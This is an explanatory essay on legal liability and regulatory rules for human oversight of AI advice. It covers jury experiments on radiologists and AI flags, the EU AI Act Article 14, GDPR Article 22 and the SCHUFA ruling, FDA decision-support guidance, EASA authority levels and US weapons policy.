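Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how people actually assign blame, rather than how they should, in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI system had either missed the problem too or found it, and some of them also learned the AI's error rates.

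| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed it, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it, and the AI's negative results are sometimes wrong (with the rate given) | About 33% |
| The radiologist missed it, but the AI found it | Nearly 75% |

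The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Bernstein suspects that people think AI is nearly perfect, and says participants were more sympathetic to radiologists once they knew about the AI's errors.

Some of this extra blame may be fair. A radiologist who has been warned about a possible bleed has more reason to look again than one who hasn't. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, ten of which show a real bleed, and the radiologist dismisses 80 of the warnings, 78 correctly and two wrongly. That spares 78 patients a false alarm, but a court will hear only about one of the two missed bleeds.

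Hindsight makes a missed abnormality harder to excuse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to forgive a trained specialist for missing it. An AI system that marks the abnormality on the image points it out before the radiologist makes a decision.

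Jurors also consider how the radiologist worked. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again concluded there was none. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. Reading every scan twice would use up time the AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second look would also protect the radiologist if the AI had missed the bleed.

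### The same treatment, with different advice

A radiologist who misses something the AI found may not have weighed its finding, which makes this an unusual kind of override. Two studies looked at doctors who deliberately accepted or rejected advice about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

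Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. A higher rating in the table means participants found the decision more reasonable.

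| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article gives the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

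The effect of departing from the AI's advice is clearest in comparisons between doctors who gave the same dose. Among Americans in 2020, a doctor lost 1.22 points if the AI had recommended something else, whether the doctor gave the standard dose or the unusual one. In 2023, the loss was 0.42 points for both doses, about a third as large. German doctors clearly marked down a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice, but the difference for the standard dose was small enough to be due to chance.

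Both groups of researchers conclude that a doctor who receives unusual advice is about equally safe accepting or rejecting it. However, their test for equivalence was loose, allowing a difference of up to half a standard deviation. In 2020, accepting the unusual advice scored significantly better than rejecting it. The ratings are also not verdicts, and jurors in a real trial would hear experts argue for both sides.

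### The incentive to go along with the AI

Together, these experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit should hesitate to override AI. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a flagged brain bleed is a false alarm. If every missed bleed went to trial and real jurors behaved like Bernstein's, dismissing the flag would carry about a 3.8% chance of losing a case, compared with 2.8% for a radiologist with the same doubts and no AI. Reporting a bleed would avoid that risk, but 95 times out of 100 the patient would have unnecessary further tests.

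This pressure could help where people ignore sound advice. Some of the clinicians who refused AI Consult's red alerts without a good reason might have read them more carefully if they had expected to answer for refusing. But liability also protects doctors who follow bad advice. The best-rated American doctor in the dose experiments accepted a standard recommendation that harmed the patient. A doctor who suspects the standard dose is wrong for a particular patient therefore has a legal reason to give it anyway. Tobia and colleagues point out that if harm is likely enough, avoiding it should outweigh that legal advantage.

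The incentive also weakens the argument that people are responsible because they were free to disagree with the software. If juries punish them mainly when they disagree and turn out to be wrong, they become less free to disagree. A hospital can promise not to penalise overrides, but that promise does not bind a jury.

Hospitals can still reduce the pressure. They could record how often each kind of AI finding turns out to be false, so a court can see the many flags a radiologist was right to dismiss. They could require a second look only for findings where a miss would be catastrophic, and ask for a short reason when the radiologist still disagrees. The reason would show a court that the radiologist had considered the finding, although a poor reason might help the patient's lawyer.

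It is unclear how strongly the fear of lawsuits affects overrides in practice, because these experiments measured how people judged a case they read about, not how clinicians behave. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by calculating their legal risk, but expect that risk to influence them indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A hospital could look for the effect by comparing how often its radiologists dismiss false flags before and after a well-publicised verdict.

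## What laws and regulators require

Regulators can set conditions before anything goes wrong, such as who must approve an action and what the software must show that person, whereas a jury judges the person with final authority afterwards. The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, and Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on which medical advice software it regulates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how much authority they leave to people, and the US Defense Department has a directive on human judgement in the use of force.

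| Rule and status in December 2026 | Must a person approve first? | May the system act on silence? | Must the person be able to understand and override? | What must someone record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: adopted, but not yet applicable | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes, in most other cases | Yes | Automatic event logs, under a separate article |
| GDPR, Article 22: applies since 2018 | Someone must take part in significant decisions, with exceptions | Only under an exception | Yes, if their involvement is to count | Enough to show compliance |
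| FDA guidance: final, not binding | Exempt software can only advise | No, for the same reason | Yes, for the software to be exempt | No log of the clinician's decision |
| EASA levels: guidance | Depends on the level | At the higher levels | Yes, up to the highest level | Operating data for monitoring and investigations |
| Defense Department directive: issued in 2023 | Not for every shot | Yes, for some weapons | Yes | Auditable design documents and data sources |

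### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes remote face recognition and many AI systems in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

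- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The first three items cover what overseers need to know to exercise authority effectively, and the last two cover their power to act. The list does not mention penalties for disagreeing or the time available, although an operator with twenty seconds can do little of what it describes. A separate duty on *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, comes closer to addressing these gaps because it requires them to give overseers the necessary authority and support.

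The duty on automation bias is weak because the provider only has to help people stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do. In the flight-task experiments, teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require approval before action. A system that acts unless vetoed can comply if the person overseeing it is able to stop it and the oversight suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

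The value of a second checker depends on how independent they are of the first. If each wrongly confirms 40 of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 will get past both. But if the same resemblance fools both of them, the number could stay close to 40. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in the flight-task experiments. The Act's requirement that the two people check "separately" may help, provided that the second does not see the first one's answer.

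High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the logs for biometric identification must show who verified each match. For other systems, the Act does not specifically require a record of who accepted or rejected a recommendation, or why. A plant's log could therefore comply with the Act but lack the entries an investigator most needs.

### When Article 14 will apply

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives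 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a company that sells one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy diagnostic software in 2030 that never had to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

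The amendments also changed the definition of a *safety component*, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience or better performance has no such function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The chemical plant's assistant would probably be a safety component if its maker sells it to prevent overflows. Whether Article 14 then applies depends on the equipment the assistant is part of. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, which the Commission must adopt in time for August 2028.

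By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including Article 14's requirements on oversight. Guidelines on applying the two sets of rules together are due a day earlier. Until standards are published, companies have some national guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, but that guideline is based on the Act's 2024 text.

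The Act's related duty on staff understanding of AI is already weaker. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Organisations that do not want to wait can look to an older law, the GDPR. The researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests taking cues from it in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Digital Omnibus on AI leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged, but the Commission separately proposed rewording it in November 2025, so anyone relying on its exact terms should check whether that change has gone through.

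Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive information.

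An organisation cannot avoid the GDPR's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve every result as a token gesture. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It argued that it supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

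The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise people would lack legal protection, because the lender would make the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency that did know could say it had decided nothing.

The court based its ruling on what people do with a recommendation, rather than on their formal authority over it. A loan officer may be free to ignore a score, but if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the decision has in effect been made before the officer gets involved. The court did not set a percentage threshold, and a high rate of agreement would be poor evidence on its own, as it is with approvals of AI agents' requests. Better evidence would be whether officers look at anything besides the score, and what they do when other information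 contradicts it.

### The FDA and urgent decisions

In the US, a 2016 law exempts some medical advice software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption's four criteria. The first two limit the data the software can use, which excludes software that analyses scans, for example. The third requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The fourth requires that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

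The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data and present the most important information first to avoid overload. In one of the agency's examples, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that ranks treatments for depression fails this criterion because it does not give the doctor the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify the studies that best match the patient.

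Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, no matter how clear its explanations are, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. Software that fails the criterion counts as a medical device, so the FDA can regulate it, but failing does not ban it.

The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that urgency now belongs under the fourth. The move matters because the agency has relaxed the third criterion. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart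 trouble from a few routine measurements can benefit from this, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A day is evidently too short in the heart example, but developers have to guess the limit for other conditions.

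For decisions that can wait, the FDA's approach relies on professionals being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but they may not do so. A developer who adds a good explanation may therefore avoid device regulation altogether, even if doctors seldom read it. In Zhang's experiments, explanations also tended to make people accept wrong suggestions more often when decisions were hardest.

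Rules for newer systems are at an early stage. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much an error would matter. It notes that these tools range from those that inform patients to those that can start clinical orders. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

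### Levels of authority in European aviation

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. EASA's concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024, gives guidance to companies that want to certify machine-learning systems. It classifies those systems by how much authority the pilot, controller or other user keeps.

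| Level | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

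EASA's detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2. As a system takes on more of the work, EASA asks for more evidence about how it explains its outputs and works with people. At level 2B, the person and the system work toward a shared goal and adjust who does what as they go, so the person needs to know what the system is doing, and the system needs to track what the person is doing.

This is more informative than simply requiring a human in the loop, because the developer has to state how much authority the user keeps. But the levels describe authority as designed. A controller with four seconds to assess a suggested route has "full" authority at level 1B, but that authority may not be effective. The approach therefore depends on EASA's other requirements, including that the system give its explanation in time for the user to act on it.

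### US policy on the use of force

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text dates from January 2023, and later policy may have amended it.

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US government has explained that the required human judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander may exercise it hours before the weapon fires.

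Other provisions require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further human input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

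Some weapons do not need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description. The Defense Department's response to urgency is nearly the opposite of the FDA's, which regulates urgent software more closely because the doctor has no time to check it. A reason for the department's exemption is that everyone on the base could die while waiting for approval. But Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which shows that such systems still need thorough testing, whoever approves them.

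### One sepsis alert under two regimes

Suppose a company sells software that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads test results from the patient's record, raises an alarm and recommends antibiotics. A doctor must order the drugs, and nothing happens if nobody responds to the alarm.

In the US, software that detects sepsis and alerts a doctor is a medical device. The FDA lists it as an example that fails the third and fourth criteria for exemption from device regulation. Adding "the final decision is yours" or a longer explanation would not exempt it, because the doctor would still have little time. The company could probably avoid device regulation with a different product that suggests follow-up options for patients recovering from sepsis. The guidance does not cover whether the hospital should log the doctor's answer or what it should do if the alarm goes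 unanswered.

In the EU, the alert would also be a medical device, and very probably a high-risk AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act would apply from 2 August 2028, unless the company had already sold the same model before then or the Commission had limited how the article applies to medical devices. The company would have to help doctors understand the alert's limits and let them override it. The software would have to keep event logs, but the Act would not require them to include the doctor's reason for rejecting the alert.

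Now suppose the company changes the default, so that the software orders antibiotics after ten minutes unless a doctor objects. The software was already a device under US law, but the FDA would have to consider a far greater risk. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act would not forbid the change outright, but the company would have to show that the oversight suited the risk. If no doctor saw the alert, the order would be a decision based solely on automated processing of health data. Article 22 of the GDPR would then generally require either the patient's explicit consent, which a patient with sepsis may be too ill to give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

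A harder case falls between these two versions, where a doctor approves every order but never looks at the patient. The data protection guidelines suggest that this would not count as real human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling suggests the same, but it concerned a credit score that one company passed to another, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a hospital alert.

### Rules that require a person but do not test them

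If the company tested the alert in a simulator and doctors ordered antibiotics for 140 of 200 patients with false alarms, they would have caught only 30% of the errors. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 states whether that is good enough. This illustrates Green's objection that oversight policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system well enough, and that testing for either will be complex.

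Regulators reasonably intend the person to be one safeguard among several. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. A single minimum catch rate would make little sense, because a person who catches 30% of a system's errors might be a useful safeguard if the system seldom errs but a disastrous one if it often does. The FDA's approach to software for urgent decisions is even better. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to check the software's advice, and regulates the software as a medical device instead.

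This answer justifies having no universal pass mark, but not leaving the catch rate unmeasured. A company that relies on doctors to make its alert safe needs some idea of how often they catch a wrong one. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". The AI Act offers a firmer basis for requiring this, since Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Regulators or standards bodies could interpret this as covering the human check too.

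Britain's nuclear regulator already expects plant owners to show that operators can respond in the time available, so such a demand is workable. A medical regulator could similarly ask the maker of a medical alert to insert false alarms among real ones, at a realistic rate and on a busy ward, and report how many of the false alarms doctors caught and how many real ones they dismissed. The maker would then have to show that the alert is safe enough when doctors perform only that well.
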